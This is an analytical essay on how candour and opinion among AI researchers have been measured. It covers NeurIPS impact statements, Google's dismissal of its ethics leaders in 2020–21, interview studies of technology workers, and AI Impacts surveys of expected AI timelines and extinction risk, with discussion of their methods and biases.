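Opt-out rates were 11% for papers by academics alone, 7% for papers from industry alone and 9% for collaborations. Only eight purely industrial papers opted out, so the gap between academia and industry may be due to chance. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States had longer statements than those from China (182 words versus 135), which could reflect different attitudes or the difficulty of writing in English.

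Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", leaving out negated uses. Synonyms of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements and synonyms of "negative" in 80%, with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. Ashurst and colleagues call the count a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but the count would miss it.

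Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements and used thematic analysis, identifying recurring themes in the texts and sorting passages under them. They looked at which effects authors described, how they described them and what remedies they suggested. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% of the sample discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any, and some wrote only about benefits to their own technical field.

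Both studies cover only accepted papers, so they can't show what impact statements the other 7,000 or so submissions contained, or what accepted authors changed after review.

### How a statement is coded, and what the coding misses

Suppose a paper on recognising people by the way they walk ends with this invented statement:

*Our method could help hospitals track patients' recovery after surgery. Like any recognition technology, it might be misused, and we urge practitioners to take care.*

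A coder first divides the statement into separate consequences, here the hospital use and the misuse. The coder then records valence, which is whether the author presents each consequence as good or bad. The hospital use is positive and the misuse is negative. The coder also judges specificity, which is whether the author says who would be affected and how. The hospital use is specific because the author names a place, a group of people and a purpose. The misuse is vague because it could mean anything from stalking to police surveillance. The coder may also record that the author describes both effects as uncertain ("could", "might") and leaves prevention to practitioners.

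A word count would probably score this statement zero for both "positive" and "negative". A yes-or-no code for "mentions negative effects" would score it the same as a page-long analysis of surveillance. Coding specificity separately shows that the statement gives a concrete benefit but only a vague harm.

A second coder reads the same statements independently. If each coder finds a negative effect in 80% of them, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

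Even perfect agreement would show only that the coders had read the words in the same way. The gait statement would get the same codes whether its author wrote it after weeks of worrying about surveillance or adapted it from somebody else's paper in ten minutes. Coding also can't detect harms that the authors discussed among themselves but left out of the statement, which are what a measure of candour most needs to detect.

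*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous survey of 50 researchers recruited through Slack, email lists and social media, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most submitters spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and about 84% wrote it without help from anyone other than their co-authors. More than 75% believed that reviewers did not take it into account. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it."

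Others valued the exercise because it made them reflect. Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right framing by 56% to 44%, and 92% said that examples would have helped them most. Only about 37 submitters responded, all volunteers, so these percentages can't be generalized to the thousands of people who submitted papers. The survey does show that some authors treated the statement as a formality and were willing to say so anonymously, though they would be unlikely to say so in the paper itself.

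### What happened when the demand eased

For 2021 the new chairs dropped the compulsory impact statement, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist on good research practice, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" NeurIPS encouraged such a discussion, but omitting it was not grounds for rejection.

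Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, 90% of accepted papers had included at least an attempt at one. To check for missed statements, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the remaining 1,566 papers and found none. The sample is too small to rule out missed statements in about 22% of those papers, but that would raise the 2021 share to only 48%.

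The fall overstates how many authors had written statements only because they were required. In 2021 the statement became optional, and any discussion of harms counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for other material. Authors with only benefits to report also had less reason to write a statement. Even so, such a steep fall within a year suggests that the rule accounted for many of the 2020 statements. Determining whether the remaining third was an improvement on 2019 would require a similar count of earlier papers.

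Liu and colleagues then coded a random sample of 231 statements from 2021. In 36% of them, authors discussed positive effects, sometimes exclusively, although NeurIPS had asked about negative ones. Authors often attributed the danger to malicious users (14%) or improper uses of the method (18%) rather than to their own work. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five papers (2.2%) they had carried one out. Those five papers are the best evidence in the sample that concern about harm affected the research as well as the statements.

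### Box-ticking and foresight

Critics feared that researchers would treat ethics as a formality to complete after their research. Prunkl and colleagues described this worry and a second one, that computer scientists lack the training to predict social effects. A shallow forecast might also reassure readers who would otherwise have looked for the risks themselves.

In an earlier experiment, a British funding body asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects, including risks to society. Most applicants listed minor hazards such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The few who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

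Prunkl and colleagues defend the requirement, arguing that researchers know better than anyone where their methods fail and can often foresee the likely applications. Researchers can therefore give policymakers or other experts an early warning without predicting the whole social outcome. Readers could also use the statements to see which risks the field agrees on, and writing them might influence what younger researchers choose to study. Ashurst and colleagues add that one year, with little official guidance, was too short a trial.

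The 2021 statements support the narrower claim about technical knowledge. One paper on removing noise from images warned that its model might fail if real noise didn't follow the assumed distribution, a useful point that an outsider could easily miss. Statements about wider social harms tended to repeat a short list of dangers, such as deepfakes and surveillance.

The timing of the statements is harder to defend, because researchers have already collected their data and run their experiments when they submit a paper. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), which describes an ethics review at the start of projects, calls conference requirements worthwhile but says they come too late to begin the discussion of ethics.

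### Later evidence from checklists and ethics flags

NeurIPS has kept the checklist and now asks about positive as well as negative effects. Its instructions, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), say that any paper without a checklist will be rejected before review, but that answering "No" or "NA" is generally not a ground for rejection. The answers can mislead. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "Yes" to the question on broader impacts and explains that its mostly theoretical work raises no social or ethical concern. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No" because it discusses only benefits. Counting "Yes" answers would rank the first paper above the second, although neither discusses a harm and the second is more direct about the omission.

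The language-technology conferences ACL and EMNLP have required a section on limitations since 2022. *What Limits Us?* (2026) reports that only 95 accepted papers (0.60%) lacked one, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. A firm rule can evidently get almost everyone to write something, but it is easier to admit that a method was tested only on English than that it could help criminals. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that most of a sample of papers on attacking and defending language systems didn't mention misuse, although it is an obvious concern in that field. Researchers on different papers also disagreed about whether their work could do harm at all.

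The most direct test of conduct comes from another conference, ICLR, which publishes rejected papers with their reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, identified 1,857 ICLR submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that were later rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of these to later public versions and compared the two versions on the point the reviewer had raised. In 217 cases they saw no relevant change, and in 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording. In the other 76 (17%), the authors had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or adding safety tests.

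Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' encouraging finding that, at NeurIPS 2021, authors who replied to ethics reviewers' suggestions were always open to adopting at least some of them. Two-thirds of those ethics reviews asked authors to add material, and only 6% asked them to remove any.

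Many ethics flags at NeurIPS in 2021 were mistaken. If ICLR's were similar, some of the 83% of authors who didn't change their methods or procedures were right not to. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also doesn't compare how authors respond to ethical and technical criticism, and they may ignore technical criticism just as often. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed, and one of them called peer review "really about an editorial process". Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before the experiments are finished.

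## Google's dismissal of its AI ethics leaders, 2020–2021

In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked some researchers to write less about possible harms, the opposite of what ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly asked of authors. A dispute over one paper led to the departure of both leaders of Google's 12-person AI ethics team. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020, and Google fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Thousands of people protested publicly. In later interviews, people doing similar work at technology companies cited Gebru's departure as evidence that their jobs were risky.

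### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with four Google colleagues and some outside researchers. The paper's criticisms of very large language models included the energy they use and the prejudices they can reproduce. Google had a commercial interest in such models and, as Fortune (2020) noted, was already using one for parts of its search results.

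Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from Gebru and one from Google. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. The policy staff sent no comments for two months. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. Google let her manager read her a confidential document of objections but would not tell her who had written it. She sent a detailed reply, which by her account Google ignored.

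Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that the authors had ignored relevant research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru and Dean could both be right about the timing, since she was describing early notice to the policy staff and he was describing the formal review of a finished paper.

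According to Vice's *Google’s Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google met her conditions for staying, and otherwise to negotiate a date for leaving. One condition was that Google reveal who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Dean refused and told staff that he accepted her decision to resign. Gebru said she had asked to discuss "a last date" after her holiday, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google cut off her email account before she returned.

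Google and Gebru agree that she set conditions for staying, and Google has said it "expedited" her exit. They disagree about whether she resigned. Google also reportedly objected to an email in which Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, calling it inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Google didn't need to object to her conduct to accept a resignation, so the objection makes her exit look more like a dismissal.

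Mitchell's case is clearer, since nobody disputes that Google fired her. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that Google fired her for moving electronic files outside the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her statement concerns her motive, so both accounts may be true. A version of the disputed paper that appeared online in January 2021 listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said through a lawyer that Google had ordered her name removed.

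### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had tightened its control over research papers before the dispute became public. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports that Google had added a step to its standard review, which checked papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis, China, the oil industry, COVID-19 and bias in Google's own services.

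Three employees said the policy began in June 2020, six months before Gebru left, so it can't have been a response to the controversy. Reuters could not determine whether her paper had been reviewed under the policy.

Reuters found that Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One was about content recommendation systems, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding real challenges. In the draft, they had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they no longer mentioned YouTube. In another paper, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

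The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. In February 2021 one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues about edits he called "deeply insidious". According to Dastin and Dave, he wrote that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. That could explain the removal of a word like "breach", but "concerns" is not a legal term.

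Comparing a draft with the published version comes close to measuring candour directly, because the draft records what the authors wanted to say. The comparison may understate the gap if they had already softened the draft because they expected objections. Three papers are also too few to show how often Google's researchers had to make such changes. Dean said they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and Reuters learned of these three from internal messages and people who were willing to talk.

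### Public protest and everyday candour

Within days of Gebru's departure, 1,600 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). They demanded that Google explain its decision to reject the paper and commit to academic freedom. By February 2021, nearly 2,700 employees had signed, along with about 4,300 people outside the company. Members of the ethics team also demanded that Google's chief executive reinstate Gebru, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*.

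The signatories were a small fraction of Google's workforce, and their number doesn't measure what everyone else thought. Some employees later left, including Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, who joined the independent institute that Gebru founded in December 2021. Giving up a job at Google is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, although Hanna and Baker both had another job to go to.

On 19 February 2021 Google Research executives told staff at a meeting that they were working to regain trust. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported Mitchell's firing the same day. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Google promised a questionnaire by the end of June to assess a project's risks and help its authors through the review. It said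 most papers would need no extra vetting. It also put a vice president, Marian Croak, in charge of ten teams and hired consultants to assess racial equity in its AI organisation.

These were changes to rules and management. A clearer review process can still block a critical paper, so the promises alone don't show that researchers became freer to publish.

Protest can grow while everyday candour shrinks because the two carry different risks. In Kuran's model, people speak up when they expect enough others to do the same. The letter gave Gebru's supporters that assurance, but it did little for an engineer objecting alone to a product in a meeting, who had also just seen two senior critics lose their jobs. Four Google researchers told Reuters in December that the company was starting to interfere with studies of harm. Mitchell was the only one Reuters named, and Google fired her two months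 later. Even if Google fired her only for moving files, her colleagues could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

The evidence that they did so is mixed. Two months after Gebru left, Carlini criticised Google's lawyers under his own name in an email to hundreds of colleagues. Employees who were afraid to speak in 2021 may also have been just as afraid in 2019, before the dispute. Fortune (2020) reported that the US labour board had accused Google, in a separate case, of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism".

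### What technology workers said about speaking up

Reuters' reporting is about Google. The main interview studies describe the wider industry, and they can't show how Google's staff in particular changed.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They started with a list of 85 professionals, found more through referrals and LinkedIn, and contacted over 150. The published study disguises the companies, and the fact that one of its four authors worked at Google Research does not make it a study of Google.

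Most interviewees said that colleagues were friendly towards their work, but few interviewees had the authority to delay a launch or require a change. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and user numbers, so an ethics worker who wanted to slow a product down had to show that doing so would benefit the business. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

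Raising a concern therefore depended on individuals, who bore the risk. One man had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees cited Gebru as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field. Their comments are the most direct link between the incident and a fear of speaking up, but they show what people believed about the risk, and people may have believed it before the incident.

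Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied software engineers more broadly. Their survey, which ran from May to August 2022, asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They advertised it on Twitter, message boards and the Stack Overflow blog, and at a developers' meetup. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

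Engineers found it harder to raise concerns that threatened more of the business. One engineer's employer investigated enthusiastically when he reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, but his manager threatened to fire him when he objected to a feature that could wrongly deny people flood insurance. An engineer at a payday lender thought it pointless to object because his concern was the lending itself. A company may therefore look open to concerns if researchers ask only about technical faults.

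Some people raised ethical concerns without calling them that. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study worried that a face identification project would lead to surveillance, but told his managers that the team didn't have enough staff for it. He got the project changed to a less worrying one. A record of that meeting would show a successful objection about resources and no ethical concern.

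Others said nothing and did the work badly. One respondent deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters. Engineers who needed their salary or depended on a work visa were less free to refuse, and some feared that former employers would blacklist them. Having savings or no dependants made it easier to act.

For a later study, *Power and Play* (2024), researchers recruited three corporate teams and one team of activists to play a game meant to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. The members of each team already knew one another. Watching colleagues talk avoids some errors of memory, although people may speak more freely in a game than when a product is at stake. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that standard AI ethics tools favour numbers and so make complaints based on personal experience seem less legitimate. If so, a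 company could encourage staff to report measurable bias while discouraging them from describing discrimination they have faced.

A larger survey suggests that such misgivings are common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret doesn't show whether they spoke up, and the survey wasn't about Google or limited to AI researchers.

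### Where interviews fail

Interviewers can measure candour by asking people in confidence what they thought and what they said at work, then comparing the answers. But both answers depend on memory. Someone who kept quiet about a biased product in 2019 may sincerely say in 2022 that she did so because of what happened to Gebru, even though Gebru was still at Google in 2019. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may distort interviewees' accounts and that people may describe themselves as braver than they were.

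The people who agree to talk are also unusual. Former employees are often easier to reach and have less to lose, but those who left over a dispute may remember the company as more hostile than those who stayed do. At most one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study probably missed some of the people with the least freedom to speak. Widder and colleagues, in contrast, may have recruited too many people with a story of conflict, since such people had more reason to answer, and they say their results can't show how common any concern is.

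Four of Ali and colleagues' 25 interviewees refused to be recorded, and others worried that readers might identify them. Disguising the companies helped protect the interviewees, but it also prevents readers from comparing Google with its rivals.

Some interviewees may not be candid. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems "rarely surface" there because the company was well managed. The researchers knew that academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Without that knowledge, they would have had little reason to doubt him.

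### Testing for a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid legitimate speech or research because they fear punishment, even if nobody has forbidden it. Researchers could test for this at Google by comparing the topics it published on before and after December 2020 with those of similar laboratories. If the share of papers about harms from a company's own products fell at Google but not at the other laboratories, fear would be one possible explanation.

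The share of Google's papers that discuss harms could also fall because of departures. If the ethics team had written many of those papers, the share would fall even if nobody who stayed changed topic. Following only the authors who stayed would avoid this error. The analyst would also need to separate the effects of the dismissals from those of the sensitive topics policy. This is difficult because the policy began only six months earlier and papers can take months to appear.

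Counting papers by topic would miss changes in tone. The paper on recommendation systems, for example, would count as research on responsible AI both before and after its authors removed their warnings. Comparing drafts with published versions, as Reuters did, would catch such edits if an analyst could get both versions for a random sample of papers from before and after the dismissals. But it would measure what reviewers changed and miss any subject that researchers avoided out of fear, because there would be no draft to compare.

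Neither Ali and colleagues nor Widder and colleagues tried to measure a change of this kind, and neither study includes interviews from before Gebru left. A list experiment could estimate how many researchers have dropped a topic for fear of their employer without asking anyone to admit it. Showing that the dismissals caused this would also require a survey of Google's researchers from before they happened, and it is too late to run one.

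## Surveys before and after ChatGPT, 2016–2024

The field's reaction to ChatGPT is easier to study than the effect of Google's dismissals, because there are surveys from before its release. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released the chatbot. AI Impacts then put most of the same questions to new samples in October 2023 and December 2024. During those years some of the best-known AI researchers began warning the public about human extinction, and the surveys give some idea of whether their colleagues were changing their minds too.

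### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release was a success, but like a public incident it drew sudden attention to a subject that few people outside the field had followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

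Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google between the two letters. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He also said he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Hinton had changed his mind and become freer to speak, and even he might have found it hard to say how much each contributed to his warnings.

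In 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's survival. Many were more worried about how fast companies were racing one another, and many doubted that a pause would happen. Treating every signature as agreement with the letter's gravest fears would therefore overestimate how common those fears were. Those who signed without expecting a pause were also acting partly for strategic reasons, even if their worry was sincere.

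### Four rounds of one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the first three AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. The figures for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

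| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Want more safety research | Extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 49% | Not asked |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 68% | Median 5% |
| 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | About 14% | 2047 | 70% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 72% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

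High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To estimate when this will happen, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three pairs of a probability and a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For the extinction question, respondents gave the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. AI Impacts gave other respondents variants of this question, but the table includes only answers to this wording.

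Expectations about timing changed most. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year over the previous six years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious causes, but every AI researcher had heard of them, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved by only one year on average, partly because respondents had already expected most of them within a decade or so.

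Estimates of danger did not rise in the same period. The median answer to the extinction question stayed at 5%. AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

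Most researchers also continued to attribute concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The share was 59% in 2022 and 55% in October 2023, after both open letters.

If a general rise in private fear had caused the warnings of 2023, these figures should have risen too. They fit better with a worried minority that had become freer to speak, or that journalists had started to call. But the signatories themselves could still have become much more afraid, because a few hundred prominent people would not noticeably change the average of a sample drawn from thousands of authors.

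Much of the measured rise in concern came before ChatGPT. Grace (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% to 68% over the same period. GPT-2's staged release, the NeurIPS impact statements and the dispute at Google all happened in those years, as did the release of several generations of better models. With six years between the surveys, the rise can't be attributed to any one of these.

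The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers found 68% support for safety research, but it used a new definition, which may have raised the figure. In 2022, AI Impacts returned to its 2016 definition and again found 68% support, 19 points higher than in 2016. The new definition can't explain that increase, since the 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same one.

Researchers can support safety research without committing to do it themselves. AI Impacts told some respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system would do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. In 2023, 54% said this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

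### How much changed in 2024

The median answer to the extinction question doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If few choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%.

In 2023, AI Impacts used three wordings of the question, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. The pooled figure was about 47%, already close to half. For 2024, Portfolio reports a pooled figure of 51%. A rise of four or five percentage points was therefore enough to double the median. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two points.

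Neither number shows much about how far researchers disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania interprets the 2024 results as showing that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that experts can't agree on anything about this question. That seems right for the size of the danger, but they agree more on other matters, including the need for safety research.

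Other answers from 2024 were mixed. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024, but the total share who preferred slower progress hardly changed, going from 35% to 34%. The share who preferred faster progress fell from 39% to 34%. Although the field had become a little more worried about the worst outcome, it was, if anything, a little less worried about the most familiar ones. The share who thought false information spread by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%.

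Researchers gave all these answers before the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, but the results came out in September 2026. A reader who saw only the headline figure of 10% could have mistaken it for a reaction to those incidents. Portfolio presented the results as background to several weeks of warnings from AI insiders, though it gave the date of the fieldwork and noted that the data were more than 18 months old. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reported the results in an article that also covered the attack.

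The December 2024 survey can serve as a baseline for measuring that reaction if someone asks the same questions again. Later studies can't replace a repeat survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 international experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. But those results could be as limited as $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than extinction. A Cybernews poll of October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reached only 103 researchers and used different questions.

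### Who answers the email

A survey of this kind can show a change of opinion even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 30% of a field of 1,000 researchers are very concerned about AI in two successive years. In the first year, everyone is equally likely to answer the survey, and 100 people do. Thirty of them are very concerned, so the survey correctly shows 30%.

In the second year, after months of headlines, 15% of the 300 very concerned researchers reply, as do 8% of the other 700. That gives 45 replies from the first group and 56 from the second. About 45% of respondents are now very concerned, and a journalist would report that concern had risen by half. The overall response rate would not reveal this change in who replied, since it has only risen from 10% to 10.1%.

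This non-response bias distorts a trend only if the bias changes between surveys. If very concerned researchers had been equally overrepresented in both years, both surveys would have shown 45%. That figure would have been wrong, but readers would have correctly concluded that nothing had changed.

A small difference in response rates could explain the 2024 result. Suppose that 47% of researchers really gave extinction at least a 10% chance in both years, and that the 2023 survey measured this correctly. The 2024 survey would show 51% if those researchers answered at a rate of 11% and the others at 9.4%, a difference that could easily go unnoticed. The bias needed to cast doubt on the whole series is much larger. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as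 others. If 40% of respondents then gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the true share among all researchers would be only about 20%.

AI Impacts has tried to limit the effect of researchers' opinions on who answers its surveys. Grace says the 2022 invitation was vague about the subject and did not mention risk, so people could not easily use their views on risk to decide whether to answer. AI Impacts offered most participants $50 for about 15 minutes, hoping the money would matter more to them than the wish to express an opinion, though she doubts it changed the response rate much. For the 2016 survey, her team compared respondents with a random group of non-respondents and found that their demographics were similar. Grace and colleagues checked further in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

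These checks are reassuring about age, location and seniority, but they don't measure the opinions of people who didn't reply. A vague invitation also hides the survey's subject less well each time, because the series is now famous and some researchers may guess the subject from the sender. The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% to 10%, which leaves more room for error. One reader of Grace's results wished for a couple of questions on the registration form of a big conference, which would help a great deal because almost everyone who attends has to fill it in.

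Changes in who is invited could also affect the results. AI Impacts contacts researchers who have recently published at leading venues. In 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In 2023, respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the old ones, so the expansion probably didn't cause the differences from 2022. But each round uses a new list of authors, so the series can't show how much of the change since 2016 comes from newcomers.

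The 2024 survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran it think so because they drew their sample from conferences where these companies publish less and less. The secrecy that followed GPT-2 therefore also affects how well surveys measure opinion, since staff drop out of the sample when their laboratory stops publishing. These staff members' opinions about their laboratory's systems are the ones an incident is most likely to change.

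### The dispute over the extinction question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and refused to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, an assumption that not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents had analysed the risks carefully, and wanted research on each risk instead.

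Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members give high priority to extinction risks.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In response to the charge of bias, she said she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts says it asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways in 2023 and got similar answers, with medians of 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth.

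Dietterich's point about the assumption matters less than one might expect, because removing the assumption evidently didn't make respondents less worried. Only one of the four wordings told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and it produced the lowest share of people answering 10% or more (38%). The other three asked about future AI without that assumption and produced shares of 41% to 51%.

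His broader complaint is harder to answer. All four wordings mention human extinction, which may suggest that a sensible person should give it a probability above zero. Agreement between the four can't rule this out, because they would all share the fault. The scope of the question also matters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study that asked only about extinction, and only by 2100. Its median estimates were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record in forecasting. These could differ from AI Impacts' results because the question was narrower or because the people were different.

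Wording had a much bigger effect on the forecasts of timing. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about all *occupations*. The two milestones ought to be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2047 and the occupations milestone by 2116. In 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098. The form of the question also mattered when the milestone was the same. In 2023, people who chose a year for a given probability expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who chose a probability for a given year expected a 50% chance within 34 years.

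These differences make the absolute dates unreliable, but the changes between surveys may still be reliable if any bias stays the same from one survey to the next. The forecasts for both milestones moved earlier from 2022 to 2023, and again in 2024. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. AI Impacts kept almost all of its questions identical from 2016 to 2023 to allow such comparisons.

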